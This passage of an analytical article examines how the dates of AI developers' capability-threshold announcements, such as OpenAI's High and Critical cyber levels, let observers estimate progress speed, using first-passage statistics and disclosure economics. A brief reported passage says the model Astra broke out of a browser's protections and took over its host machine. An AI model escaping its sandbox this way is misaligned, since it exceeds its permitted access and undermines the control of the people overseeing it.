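# What the Timing of AI Capability-Threshold Announcements Reveals About the Speed of Progress

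## What a threshold announcement says, and what its date adds

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system either has or has not reached. Companies that build the most advanced systems write such thresholds into their safety policies, mostly for dangerous abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promise particular precautions for any system that reaches one. When a company announces that a system has reached a threshold, outsiders learn nothing about how the system works. But each announcement has a date, and outsiders can use the dates of several announcements to estimate how fast the company's systems are improving. They can make the same inference about anyone who reports progress in steps, including a government with a nuclear programme.

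The crossing is the moment a developer's best system reaches a threshold. The announcement is the public statement that this has happened, and it may come later. The discloser is the party that makes the announcements, and an observer is any rival, regulator or investor that draws conclusions from them.

The first AI company published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. The Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model being assessed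 has not reached.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, defines two cybersecurity thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets, or by automating the search for useful software flaws and the writing of code that exploits them. A model reaches Critical if, with the right tools and no human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

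A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored, and in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) it admits that its safety requirements slow the release of models. Crossing a threshold can therefore slow a developer down, which matters to anyone who uses the dates of crossings to measure speed.

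OpenAI decides by judgment whether a model has crossed a threshold. It first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may be near the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores with its other evidence, including how sound the tests were, and may ask human experts to study the model further. OpenAI also treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompting may later improve its performance. So even OpenAI knows only when it became convinced that a model had crossed a threshold, not exactly when the crossing happened.

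The lag is the time between a model crossing a threshold and the developer announcing it. Part of the lag arises because the developer does not yet know of the crossing, and part because it chooses to wait. An observer usually cannot tell how much each contributes. Some lags are short, at least when counted from the developer's own conclusion. In August 2026, one day after concluding that it could not rule out Critical ability in a model named Astra, OpenAI announced that conclusion (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It took more than three further weeks to confirm the crossing.

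A developer may prefer a yes-or-no statement to a score because a score reveals more to rivals. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems to retrieve hidden files, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Neither model counted as High, since OpenAI did not treat any model that way in cybersecurity until the following February. Rivals could use the scores to measure the gain and compare it with their own systems on a similar test, but they would have seen no change from the labels alone.

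A label can also cover very different systems. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, at the same Critical level as Astra, while still recommending Astra for the hardest coding work. This vagueness is useful to a developer with secrets to keep. The public learns that a system needs stronger protection, which is the purpose of the threshold, while competitors learn little about the methods that produced it and attackers learn little about exactly what it can do. Under its framework, OpenAI may redact or summarise published results where intellectual property or safety requires it.

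Labels also have a less self-interested advantage. A threshold that describes an ability in words remains useful after a model gets the top score on any one test, although outsiders find it harder to check. Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and a perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also suspected that the model had seen some of the material before, and built a new set of 20 recent flaws.

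The bare label is a limiting case, since observers of real developers generally have more to go on than a "yes". In *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and published these results, along with an account of how the model had broken out of a web browser's protections and taken over the host machine. The bare label is still the right place to begin, because what an observer can learn from labels and dates alone is the least that a developer reveals by announcing.

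### Level, speed and trajectory

An observer may want to know how capable the discloser's best system is at a given moment, which is its level. Or the observer may care more about the average gain in capability per unit of time, which is the discloser's speed, and about whether that speed is rising, steady or falling, which is its trajectory. A threshold announcement is on its face a statement about level alone. Take an invented developer that announces every crossing on the day it happens, with thresholds that lie at known points on some scale of capability:

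| Threshold (points) | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of announcement | 1 January 2030 | 1 January 2031 | 1 July 2031 |

After the January 2030 announcement, an observer knows that the level is at least 100 and, until the next announcement, below 200. After the January 2031 announcement, the observer can also calculate a speed of 100 points in twelve months, or about 8.3 points a month. By July 2031 the developer has gained another 100 points in six months, about 16.7 a month, so its speed seems to have doubled. In general, a developer that crosses a threshold at c₁ points on date t₁ and another at c₂ points on date t₂ has an average speed of (c₂ − c₁) / (t₂ − t₁) between them. Estimating a trajectory means comparing two such speeds, which requires at least three dates. Three dates give only a hint, since one short interval may be luck.

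Announcement dates supply only the denominator of that fraction. The numerator is the amount of capability between one threshold and the next, which observers often have to guess. If the third threshold in the example had been set at 250 points, the developer would have gained 50 points in six months, the same 8.3 a month as before, and the apparent acceleration would have come only from where the threshold was set. A delay between reaching a threshold and announcing it can also create the appearance of acceleration. If the developer reached 200 points in October 2030 but didn't announce it until January, the true intervals between crossings were both nine months.

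OpenAI's framework attaches no number to the distance between High and Critical, and its definitions would not easily yield one. An earlier version had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, but OpenAI dropped the lower two in April 2025 because, it said, they played no operational part in its safety work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, accepted that Low and Medium were arguably non-functional but regretted their loss, because the four levels had let outsiders place models on a rough scale from 0 to 4. The two remaining cybersecurity thresholds can produce at most two crossing dates, which give one interval and one speed but cannot show how that speed changes. Publishing few thresholds could therefore help a developer keep its acceleration private. The European requirement to include a tier that is still out of reach has the opposite effect, since it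 leaves room for another date.

### Who wants to know

Rival developers care about speed because it determines how long their lead will last, or how long they have to catch up. For some, a competitor's crossing also has a formal consequence. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, the overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer. A rival state wants to know whether a gap in capability will become a military disadvantage before it can respond. Regulators need time to write rules and train staff, and a developer's speed shows whether they will be ready before the next threshold. Investors pay today for products that do not yet exist, and a faster developer should have them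 sooner.

Observers may use the dates of threshold announcements to infer how fast an organization is progressing, and respond with countermeasures it would rather avoid. An organization that foresees this has reason to consider its dates before it publishes any.

### Choosing a rule before knowing the facts

Economists call the general problem of choosing a rule for what others will learn, before knowing the facts to which the rule will apply, information design or Bayesian persuasion. *Dynamic Information Design* (Farhadi and Teneketzis, 2020) contrasts it with mechanism design, in which a coordinator uses payments or penalties to change people's incentives but not their information. An information designer changes only what people know. A group of American economists and game theorists led by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the mathematics in the context of the Strategic Arms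 Limitation talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, but no one applied it to information design until 2011.

A developer can raise its chance of funding through its choice of test, even when nobody lies. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's system has crossed some threshold, and will fund the developer only if the chance is at least 50%. With a perfect test, the system passes and the developer gets funded 30% of the time. Now suppose the developer chooses a laxer test, which passes every system past the threshold and three in seven of those that fall short. The system then passes 60% of the time (30% plus three-sevenths of 70%). Half of those passes come from systems past the threshold, so an investor who knows exactly how lax the test is will still pay after each one, which doubles the developer's chance of funding.

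This works only with commitment, meaning that the developer fixes the test before seeing the result and is bound to keep to it. If it could choose its message after seeing the result, the investor would discount what it said, a situation economists call cheap talk.

In the dynamic version, the facts change over time and the discloser can send messages at many moments, so the date of a message also conveys information. Farhadi and Teneketzis study a case very close to a single threshold. A system starts in one state and in each period has a fixed probability q of jumping permanently to another. The principal sees the jump, but the detector sees only the principal's messages and must say when the jump has happened. She incurs a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and c for each period of delay after the jump. The principal wants her to wait as long as possible, and he announces his rule for sending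 messages at the start. His best rule is to say nothing until a certain date, send a partly random message on that date to confuse her, and tell the truth from then on. Silence works early on because she has little reason yet to suspect a jump, and the promise of truthful reports later gives her a reason to wait for them.

Other models produce different disclosure patterns, but timing matters in each of them. Ely (2017), in *Beeps*, analysed a principal who privately watches a changing process and chooses what to tell an agent at each stage. Ball (2023), in *Dynamic Information Provision*, found that the best policy for a sender in a long relationship is to report the true state with a delay that shrinks over time and finally vanishes. One application in *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) lets the hidden fact take any value on a continuous scale. The optimal policy there reveals values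 inside a range, withholds those in the tail, and widens the range as time passes. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, found that investors interpret company managers' voluntary disclosures more favourably when they come later. This holds even though, in their model, when a manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. Investors can still infer something from the date of a disclosure because they know the manager chose it.

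A developer can follow one of two basic rules for announcing thresholds. Under a prompt rule, it announces each crossing as soon as it happens, so the announcement date shows when the threshold was crossed. Under a fixed schedule, it reports on dates set in advance, and observers learn only that a crossing happened sometime since the last report. Actual practice doesn't fit either rule exactly. In its framework, OpenAI promises results for major deployments, which ties disclosure to a release but doesn't show how long before the release the crossing happened. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company has committed to reviewing at least every six months whether its reports under European rules need an update. That is closer to a fixed schedule, though a review need not lead to a new report.

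A developer required to announce threshold crossings promptly can keep every score private and describe its system in a single word, but the date of the announcement still shows, to the day, when it crossed the threshold. Each announcement gives only coarse information. A series of them may reveal more, depending on how much observers can infer from the dates and what the developer can do to limit those inferences.

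## How crossing dates reveal speed

Under the prompt rule, outsiders who know the distance between two thresholds can divide it by the time between the announcements to get the developer's average speed. If the developer's systems improve at a constant rate, outsiders then know the speed as precisely as the developer does and can predict the date of the next crossing.

AI progress is irregular. A training run can fail, or a new method can work better than expected, so the interval between two crossings depends on luck as well as speed. To separate the two, an observer needs a model of how luck affects the interval.

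### A model of uneven progress

A common choice is Brownian motion with drift, in which the level after t months is

X(t) = μt + σW(t).

Here μ is the speed and W is standard Brownian motion, also called a Wiener process. It starts at zero and moves continuously. Its change over any period has a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a variance equal to the length of the period, and its changes over separate periods are independent. The number σ sets the size of the random part, or noise.

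Steady gains add up in proportion to time, but good and bad luck partly cancel, so the random part grows only with the square root of time. With a speed of 1.25 points a month and σ² = 0.5 per month, a developer gains 1.25 points in one month, give or take 0.71, and 30 points in 24 months, give or take 3.5. ("Give or take" here means one standard deviation, a range that covers about two-thirds of cases.)

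X sometimes falls in this model, but a developer's best system cannot get worse, because the developer can keep the old one. X is therefore better read as the state of the developer's current work. The best system corresponds to the highest value X has reached so far. Both reach each new threshold at the same time, so their crossing dates are the same.

The time that X takes to cover a spacing d varies with luck, and it follows the inverse Gaussian distribution. As Malinovskii (2018), in *On approximations for the distribution of the time of first level crossing*, explains, the name is "inverse" only in the sense that the ordinary Gaussian, or normal, distribution describes where a Brownian motion is at a fixed time, whereas the inverse Gaussian describes how long it takes to reach a fixed level. Mazzolo (2023), in *First-passage time distribution of a Brownian motion*, traces the result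 to the physicist Erwin Schrödinger in 1915. The probability density of a crossing after t months is

f(t) = d / √(2πσ²t³) × exp[ −(d − μt)² / (2σ²t) ].

The squared term compares the distance d with μt, the distance a perfectly steady developer would have covered by time t. Dates that fit the speed badly get a low density, but the reduction is smaller when the noise is large. The mean time is d/μ, the same as without noise, and the variance is dσ²/μ³. A developer with a speed of 1.25 and σ² = 0.5 therefore takes eight months on average to cover 10 points, with a standard deviation of 1.6 months. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, so a very late crossing is more likely than an equally early one.

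Other fields use the same model for hidden processes that become visible only when they cross a threshold. *Parameter inference from hitting times for perturbed Brownian motion* (Tamborrino, Ditlevsen and Lansky, 2013) gives several examples. In 1972 Lancaster used the inverse Gaussian to model the length of strikes in the United Kingdom between 1965 and 1972, assuming that a strike ends when some unobserved process reaches a limit. Engineers use it for components that fail once enough damage builds up, and neuroscientists use it for the intervals between a neuron's electrical impulses.

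### Estimating speed from the dates

A hypothetical developer has thresholds at 10, 20 and 30 points on an invented scale. It starts from zero and crosses them at months 10, 18 and 24, so the intervals are 10, 8 and 6 months. Observers know that σ² is 0.5 per month and want to estimate the developer's speed.

A standard way to answer is to compute the likelihood of each possible speed, meaning how probable the observed dates would be if that speed were the true one. Brownian motion starts afresh at each crossing, so the intervals are independent, and the likelihood of the whole sequence is the product of one inverse Gaussian density per interval. To see how it depends on μ, multiply out the square in the exponent for an interval of length t:

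−(d − μt)² / (2σ²t) = −d² / (2σ²t) + μd/σ² − μ²t / (2σ²).

The first term on the right does not contain μ, so it has no effect on the comparison between speeds. When the densities are multiplied, the exponents add up. The spacings d add up to the level of the last threshold, aₙ, and the intervals t add up to the date of the last crossing, Tₙ. The likelihood of a speed μ is therefore proportional to

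exp[ (μaₙ − μ²Tₙ/2) / σ² ].

The earlier dates have dropped out of the formula. The most likely speed is aₙ/Tₙ, the total gain divided by the total time, and its standard error is σ/√Tₙ. In the example, the speed is 30/24 = 1.25 points a month, with a standard error of √(0.5/24) = 0.14. By the same formula, the dates are about 4.5 times as probable at a speed of 1.25 as at a speed of 1.0.

This estimate is slightly too high on average, because a run of good luck brings the crossing forward. The average excess is σ²/aₙ, or about 0.02 points a month here, which is small compared with the standard error.

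The calculation assumes that observers know when the developer was at zero. Often they don't, so they measure from the first announcement. They then see a gain of 20 points in 14 months, which gives a speed of 1.43 points per month, give or take 0.19.

The total time to the last threshold also follows an inverse Gaussian distribution, even when the thresholds are unequally spaced. *Characterization of a subclass of Tweedie distributions* (2010) gives the general rule that independent inverse Gaussian times add up to another inverse Gaussian time if their means are proportional to some set of weights and their shape parameters to the squares of those weights. The times between crossings meet this condition, with the spacings between thresholds as the weights. An observer who hears only of the last crossing can therefore treat the whole period as one long interval.

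### Why a complete record adds nothing about average speed

An insider who saw the developer's level every day until the last crossing has far more data than the outsider, so one might expect the insider to estimate the speed better.

To find the insider's likelihood, cut the period into many short steps of length Δt. The gain in each step, ΔX, has a normal distribution with mean μΔt and variance σ²Δt, so its density contains the exponent −(ΔX − μΔt)² / (2σ²Δt). Multiply out the square as before. The terms that contain μ are μΔX/σ² and −μ²Δt/(2σ²). Over the whole period the small gains add up to the total gain, which is aₙ at the moment of the last crossing, and the short steps add up to Tₙ. The insider's likelihood is proportional to

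exp[ (μaₙ − μ²Tₙ/2) / σ² ],

which is exactly what the outsider had. Girsanov's theorem, which Mazzolo uses for a different purpose, makes the argument rigorous for a continuous path.

*Bayesian sequential least-squares estimation for the drift of a Wiener process* (Ekström, Karatzas and Vaicenavicius, 2019) states the same fact in terms of beliefs. Whatever someone believed about the speed beforehand, their belief after watching the entire path depends only on how much time has passed and where the path is now. Under the prompt rule, an outsider knows both at each crossing. So even if a developer publishes no scores or technical details, anyone who knows the spacing and the noise can estimate its average speed up to its last crossing as well as its own staff can.

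Once the final crossing date is known, the earlier dates reflect only luck. *Intermediate-Level Crossings of a First-Passage Path* (Bhat and Redner, 2015) derives the distribution of when a Brownian path without drift first crosses an intermediate level, given when it first reaches a final one. Adding a drift does not change the formula, because the terms in μ cancel. Since the developer reached 30 points at month 24, the date on which it reached 10 has the same distribution whether the developer is fast or slow. That distribution has a mean of eight months and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the actual date, month 10, was somewhat late.

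Adding thresholds therefore does not improve the estimate of average speed. Observers at month 24 would have put the developer's speed at 1.25, give or take 0.14, whether it had announced 30 crossings (one for each point) or only the last. More thresholds do give observers more frequent updates and, as the previous section noted, let them see how the speed changes.

The insider does gain an advantage after the last crossing. They can see how far the developer has moved toward the next threshold, while the outsider knows only that no new announcement has come.

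### Combining the dates with earlier beliefs

Observers rarely start from nothing. A rival may have a good idea of how fast developers usually progress, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine that idea with the dates. Suppose that before the first announcement an observer's belief about the speed has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. After the n-th crossing the belief is still normal, with

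mean = (m/s² + aₙ/σ²) / (1/s² + Tₙ/σ²)

variance = 1 / (1/s² + Tₙ/σ²).

The new mean is a weighted average of the observer's first guess and the estimate from the dates, aₙ/Tₙ. The weight on the dates, Tₙ/σ², grows with time. An observer who begins with a speed of 1.0, give or take 0.5, would update as follows:

| Crossing | Month | Speed from the dates alone | Speed after combining with the first guess |
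|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 1.00 ± 0.22 | 1.00 ± 0.20 |
| 20 points | 18 | 1.11 ± 0.17 | 1.10 ± 0.16 |
| 30 points | 24 | 1.25 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |

If another observer had started with a guess of 2.0, held with the same confidence, that observer would estimate the speed at 1.31 after the third announcement. The two observers' estimates, which started 1.0 apart, would now differ by 0.08, so observers who disagree strongly at first soon reach similar conclusions.

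The variance depends only on how much time has passed. Ekström and colleagues consider someone who pays a fixed cost for each month of watching and wants an accurate estimate. They show that if this person's initial belief is normally distributed, the best date to stop watching can be set at the outset. A regulator could plan in the same way. In the example, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes 50 months, and reaching 0.05 takes 200.

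### Telling acceleration from luck

The developer's intervals shrink from ten months to eight to six, which looks like acceleration. The developer covered the first 10 points at 1.0 a month and the last 10 at 1.67. The standard errors of these speeds are √(0.5/10) = 0.22 and √(0.5/6) = 0.29. The difference is 0.67, with a standard error of √(0.22² + 0.29²) = 0.37. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score of about 1.8, just short of the usual threshold of about 2 for statistical significance.

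If the speed were constant, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction about 7% of the time. Tamborrino and colleagues use a closely related test to decide whether an intervention, such as maintenance on a machine, has changed the speed of a hidden process. They reject a constant speed when a likelihood-based statistic exceeds 3.84. The statistic for the first and third intervals of the example is 3.33, so this test would not reject a constant speed.

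An exact test can also use all the intervals at once if the spacings are equal. *Bayesian Estimation of Inverse Gaussian Distribution* (2012) gives the underlying result, which Tweedie proved in 1957. For each interval, subtract the reciprocal of the average interval from the reciprocal of that interval, add up the differences, and multiply the sum by d²/σ². If the speed is constant, the product follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are intervals. In the example, the sum is 1/10 + 1/8 + 1/6 − 3/8 = 0.0167, and d²/σ² is 200, which gives 3.33 again. With two degrees of freedom, a constant speed would produce a value at least this large 19% of the time.

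The two tests give different probabilities because comparing the first interval with the last checks for one particular pattern, while the exact test checks for any unevenness. An observer can fairly use the narrower comparison if they expected acceleration before seeing the dates, but choosing it after noticing the pattern would overstate the evidence.

An observer who follows ten developers, all progressing at a constant speed, has a 29% chance of seeing at least one apparent speed-up as convincing as this one. Even the best-fitting set of changing speeds makes the dates only about five times as probable as a constant speed does, so someone who initially thought acceleration unlikely should still doubt it.

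Trajectory is much harder to estimate than speed because an estimate of speed uses the full 24 months, while each of the speeds in a comparison uses only part of them. If an observer splits a period of length T in half and compares the two halves, the standard error of the difference is 2σ/√T, twice that of the average speed. The change in speed is also usually smaller than the speed itself. In the example, the observer knows the speed to within about 12% but the change in speed only to within about 55%. Waiting longer improves the estimate slowly. If the thresholds were twice as far apart and every interval twice as long, the z-score would rise only from 1.8 to 2.6.

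A developer's own staff could detect acceleration only slightly better than an outsider who has just the crossing dates. Suppose the developer's speed rises by a constant amount each month. Staff with a daily record can see the changes within each interval, but this adds little information about the rise. If months 10, 18 and 24 had been checkpoints fixed in advance, the levels on those dates would have held seven-eighths of the information in the full record. In the example, speed seems to rise by about 0.04 points a month every month, which gives the outsider a z-score of about 1.8. An insider who found the same rise would get 1.9, so even the developer would not know for certain after two years that it was accelerating.

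Noisier progress can create a much stronger illusion. Bhat and Redner compare steady movement with noise using a ratio, which is aₙ²/(2σ²Tₙ) in the notation used here. When the ratio is much greater than 1, as in the example (37.5), the path is close to a straight line. When it is much less than 1, the path is most likely to cross an intermediate level either very early or very late. Observers might then see a long wait followed by several crossings in quick succession, even though the underlying speed had not changed.

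### When the noise is unknown

The analysis so far assumes that observers know σ. If they don't, they must estimate it from how much the intervals vary. For equally spaced thresholds, *New weighted L^2-type tests for the inverse Gaussian distribution* (2019) notes that the average interval and the sum of differences between reciprocals used in the test for acceleration together contain all the information the intervals provide about speed and noise.

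Three intervals give a very poor estimate of the noise. The confidence interval for noise in *Bayesian Estimation of Inverse Gaussian Distribution* puts the example's σ² anywhere between 0.23 and 33. The same work gives a confidence interval, which Chhikara and Folks derived in 1976, for the mean time between crossings when the noise is unknown. For the example, it runs from 4.9 to 22.3 months, so the speed could be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.05, compared with 0.97 to 1.53 when σ² was known to be 0.5.

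Unknown noise is an even bigger problem when testing for acceleration, because uneven intervals are the only evidence of noise in the dates and also the evidence of a changing speed. An observer with three dates can explain shrinking intervals as acceleration with little noise or as constant speed with a lot of it. The conclusion depends on a value of σ² from elsewhere, perhaps from the developer's published test scores or the record of similar developers. If σ² were 0.25, the z-score for acceleration would be 2.6, which most researchers would accept, but it would fall to 1.3 if σ² were 1.

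### When the speed changes

If the speed is not constant, aₙ/Tₙ still estimates the average speed over the whole period, but the current speed may differ from that average. Using the average of 1.25 points per month, an observer would expect the developer to reach 40 points at month 32. Using only the last interval, which gives a speed of 1.67, the observer would expect it at month 30. The estimate from the last interval is more up to date, but its standard error is twice as large, 0.29 against 0.14. Which forecast is better depends on how quickly speeds tend to change, and three dates are not enough to estimate that.

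In their work on interventions, Tamborrino and colleagues studied a process whose speed changes at a known date between the start and the threshold, although no one sees where the process stands on that date. Their method estimates the speeds before and after the change by repeating the whole experiment many times. In one of their simulations, the true starting speed was 1 and the estimates averaged 0.9998. A developer crosses each of its thresholds only once, so an observer has only a single run.

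Crossing dates also cannot always confirm that the Brownian model is right. Mazzolo constructed processes whose speed varies with time and position, but whose crossing times have the same distribution as those of a Brownian motion with constant speed. His examples apply only when that constant speed is negative, so the process may never reach the threshold. In those cases, even an unlimited number of crossing dates would not identify the process that produced them.

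### When progress comes in jumps

The match between insider and outsider also depends on capability rising continuously, so that it is exactly at the threshold on the day of the crossing. If a developer's best system improves only when the developer finishes a new model, the level can jump from 27 points to 35, past the threshold of 30. The outsider then learns only that the level is at least 30, while the insider knows it is 35 and would estimate the speed over 24 months at 1.46 points per month instead of 1.25.

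Malinovskii reviews a standard approximation for such cases, which replaces the jumps with a Brownian motion that has the same mean and variance. He quotes a textbook's warning that this ignores the overshoot, the amount by which a jump carries the process past the threshold. In one simple version, jumps come at random moments and their sizes follow an exponential distribution, so large jumps are rare. The Brownian motion's σ² is then twice the speed multiplied by the average jump size.

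In the example, a speed of 1.25 and a σ² of 0.5 correspond to about six small improvements a month, averaging 0.2 points each. The overshoot also averages 0.2 points, which is small compared with the distance of 30. If the developer instead released one large improvement every four months on average, worth 5 points each, the average speed would be the same, but σ² would be 12.5. After 24 months, the standard error of the speed would be about 0.7 instead of 0.14. The overshoot would average 5 points, and about one crossing in seven would carry the system past the next threshold too, so the developer would honestly announce two crossings on the same day.

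### When the spacing is unknown

An error in the spacing causes a proportional error in the estimated speed. If observers think the three thresholds span 30 points but the true figure could be anywhere from 24 to 36, the speed could be from 1.0 to 1.5. More announcements reduce the error due to luck, but they don't reduce this one if the whole scale is wrong by the same proportion.

The estimate of trajectory is affected more, because thresholds that are closer together can look like acceleration, as the previous section showed. If the thresholds in the example were actually at 10, 18 and 24 points, the developer's speed would have been 1.0 throughout.

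Crossing dates cannot distinguish a closer threshold from a faster developer. In the inverse Gaussian formula, as Tamborrino and colleagues write it, the distribution of a crossing time depends only on d/μ and d²/σ², where d is the spacing, μ is the speed and σ is the noise. If all three double, neither ratio changes, so the probability of any date stays the same. If the noise does not shrink along with the spacing, the two explanations could differ in how much the crossing times scatter, but a single interval cannot show scatter.

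Observers can make some comparisons without knowing how far apart the thresholds are. If they know only that the thresholds are evenly spaced, they can still say that the developer covered the last stretch 1.67 times as fast as the first. They can also compare two developers that use the same thresholds. If one takes eight months to get from one threshold to the next and another takes twelve, the first developer was 1.5 times as fast over that stretch, no matter how much capability lies between the thresholds. Luck still makes both comparisons uncertain, but a rival that uses the same thresholds can learn from them that it is falling behind.

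## What silence between announcements implies

After an announcement, a developer keeps working, but outsiders hear nothing until it crosses the next threshold. Under the prompt rule, they can still learn from the silence, because a fast developer would probably have crossed that threshold already. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), which defines when one piece of news is more favourable than another, gives a similar example with the opposite implication. If nobody knows how often a machine fails, a period without a failure is good news about the machine, whereas a period without a crossing is evidence that the developer is slow.

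### How probable a silence is

Suppose the next threshold lies d points above the last one. In the Brownian model, the probability that the developer goes t months without crossing it is

Φ( (d − μt) / (σ√t) ) − exp(2μd/σ²) × Φ( −(d + μt) / (σ√t) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *First passage time statistics of Brownian motion with purely time dependent drift* (2010) and *Time to reach the maximum for a stationary stochastic process* (2022) both derive versions of it. Physicists call it a survival probability, because they picture a particle that disappears when it touches a wall and ask how likely it is to still be there.

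The first term is the probability that the developer's current work is below the threshold at the end of the t months. A perfectly steady developer would be d − μt points short by then, and dividing by σ√t expresses this distance in standard deviations. The first term alone overstates the chance of silence because the level of current work can fall in this model, so some paths reach the threshold, which triggers an announcement, and then drop back below it.

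The second term removes those paths. It counts them using an imaginary second set of paths that starts at 2d, as far above the threshold as the real ones start below it, and drifts upward at the same speed. After t months these paths centre on 2d + μt, so the share of them below the threshold is Φ(−(d + μt)/(σ√t)). The weight exp(2μd/σ²) makes the two sets equally dense at the threshold at every moment. Subtracting the weighted second set from the first therefore leaves no surviving paths there, as it should, because every path that touches the threshold drops out. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) describes the imaginary paths as subtracting the particles that the wall has already absorbed.

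In the running example, the next threshold is at 40 points, and the developer announces nothing for twelve months after month 24. At a speed of 1.25 points a month, a steady developer would have gained 15 points in that time, five more than it needed. The first term is 2.1% and the second 0.5%, so the probability of the silence is about 1.6%. At a speed of 1.0 the terms are 20.7% and 3.1%, which leaves about 18%. The same calculation for shorter silences gives:

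| Months of silence | Probability at 1.25 | Probability at 1.0 | How many times as probable at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 99% | 1.1 |
| 8 | 46% | 81% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 11% | 46% | 4.1 |
| 12 | 1.6% | 18% | 11 |

Every month without an announcement is evidence for the slower speed, but the first six months hardly matter because neither developer was likely to finish that early. Most of the evidence comes after the date when observers expected the announcement.

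### Lowering the estimate

At month 24, the dates alone gave a speed of 1.25 points a month, give or take 0.14. After twelve more months without an announcement, an observer should lower that estimate to 1.07, give or take 0.12. Much of the reduction follows from the developer's work still being below 40 points at month 36, which means it has averaged less than 1.11 points a month since the start.

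The observer can also estimate the level of that work at about 38.5 points, give or take 1.1. The developer's staff know the exact level, but between announcements this gives them only a very small advantage in estimating the speed of progress. Their standard error would be 0.118, compared with the observer's 0.122.

The next crossing is probably close, about 1.4 months away on average. If it came immediately, the observer's estimate would rise from 1.07 to 40/36, or about 1.11. Under the prompt rule, estimates of speed fall gradually during a silence and jump at each announcement.

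The developer's first three intervals, of 10, 8 and 6 months, looked like acceleration, and the last implied a speed of 1.67. A developer that kept to that speed would have about one chance in 70,000 of staying silent for the next twelve months, so either the six-month interval was short in large part because of luck or the developer has slowed down since.

These figures depend on the noise. If σ² were 2 instead of 0.5, the probability of twelve months without an announcement would be 11% at a speed of 1.25 and 26% at 1.0. The silence would still favour the slower speed, but by a factor of 2.4 instead of 11.

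### When the developer can choose to stay silent

Without a rule requiring prompt announcements, silence has two more possible explanations. The developer may have crossed the threshold but not yet run the tests that would show it, or it may know it has crossed the threshold and be concealing that.

A measurement delay matters little if it is always the same length, because it shifts every announcement equally and leaves the intervals unchanged. It does matter if the next threshold takes longer to assess than the last one did. With two extra months of testing, twelve months of silence would rule out a crossing only in the first ten. The table shows that the silence would then be 4.1 times as probable at the slower speed as at the faster one, instead of 11 times.

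Concealment weakens the evidence more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer would hide the crossing, whatever its speed. Twelve silent months then have a probability of 11% at a speed of 1.25 and 26% at 1.0, which weakens the evidence about as much as quadrupling σ² does. The observer's estimate of speed falls only to 1.20, compared with 1.07 under the prompt rule. The observer should also think it 71% likely that the developer has crossed the threshold and is hiding it, because such a long silence would otherwise be very unlikely at this speed.

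If fast developers conceal more than slow ones, silence can suggest faster rather than slower progress. Suppose a developer with a speed of 1.25 would hide a threshold crossing half the time, while one with a speed of 1.0 would always announce it. The probability of silence would then be 51% for the fast developer and 18% for the slow one, so an observer who heard nothing should raise their estimate of the developer's speed.

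### Why silence can unravel

Economists have an argument that concealment of this kind should fail. Milgrom considers a salesman who has data about the quality of his product and can report or withhold them but can't lie, perhaps because the buyer can check. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer does best to assume the worst about any withheld data, and the salesman does best to disclose everything.

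Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers pay a silent salesman for average quality. The average is 3, so salesmen with a 4 or a 5 reveal it. Buyers notice that only qualities 1 to 3 remain undisclosed and lower their offer to 2, so the salesman with a 3 reveals it too. The offer falls to 1.5, the salesman with a 2 does the same, and only a salesman with a 1 stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

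If the argument held for a developer that wanted to look fast, the developer would announce each threshold crossing as soon as it happened, because observers would take silence to mean that there had been none. Voluntary disclosure would then produce the same announcement dates as a rule requiring prompt disclosure.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the reasoning on people in a simple sender-receiver game. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts for the early steps. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and saw how their guesses turned out. Observers of AI developers rarely get such feedback, since they may never learn whether a developer crossed a threshold without announcing it.

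### Doubt about what the discloser knows

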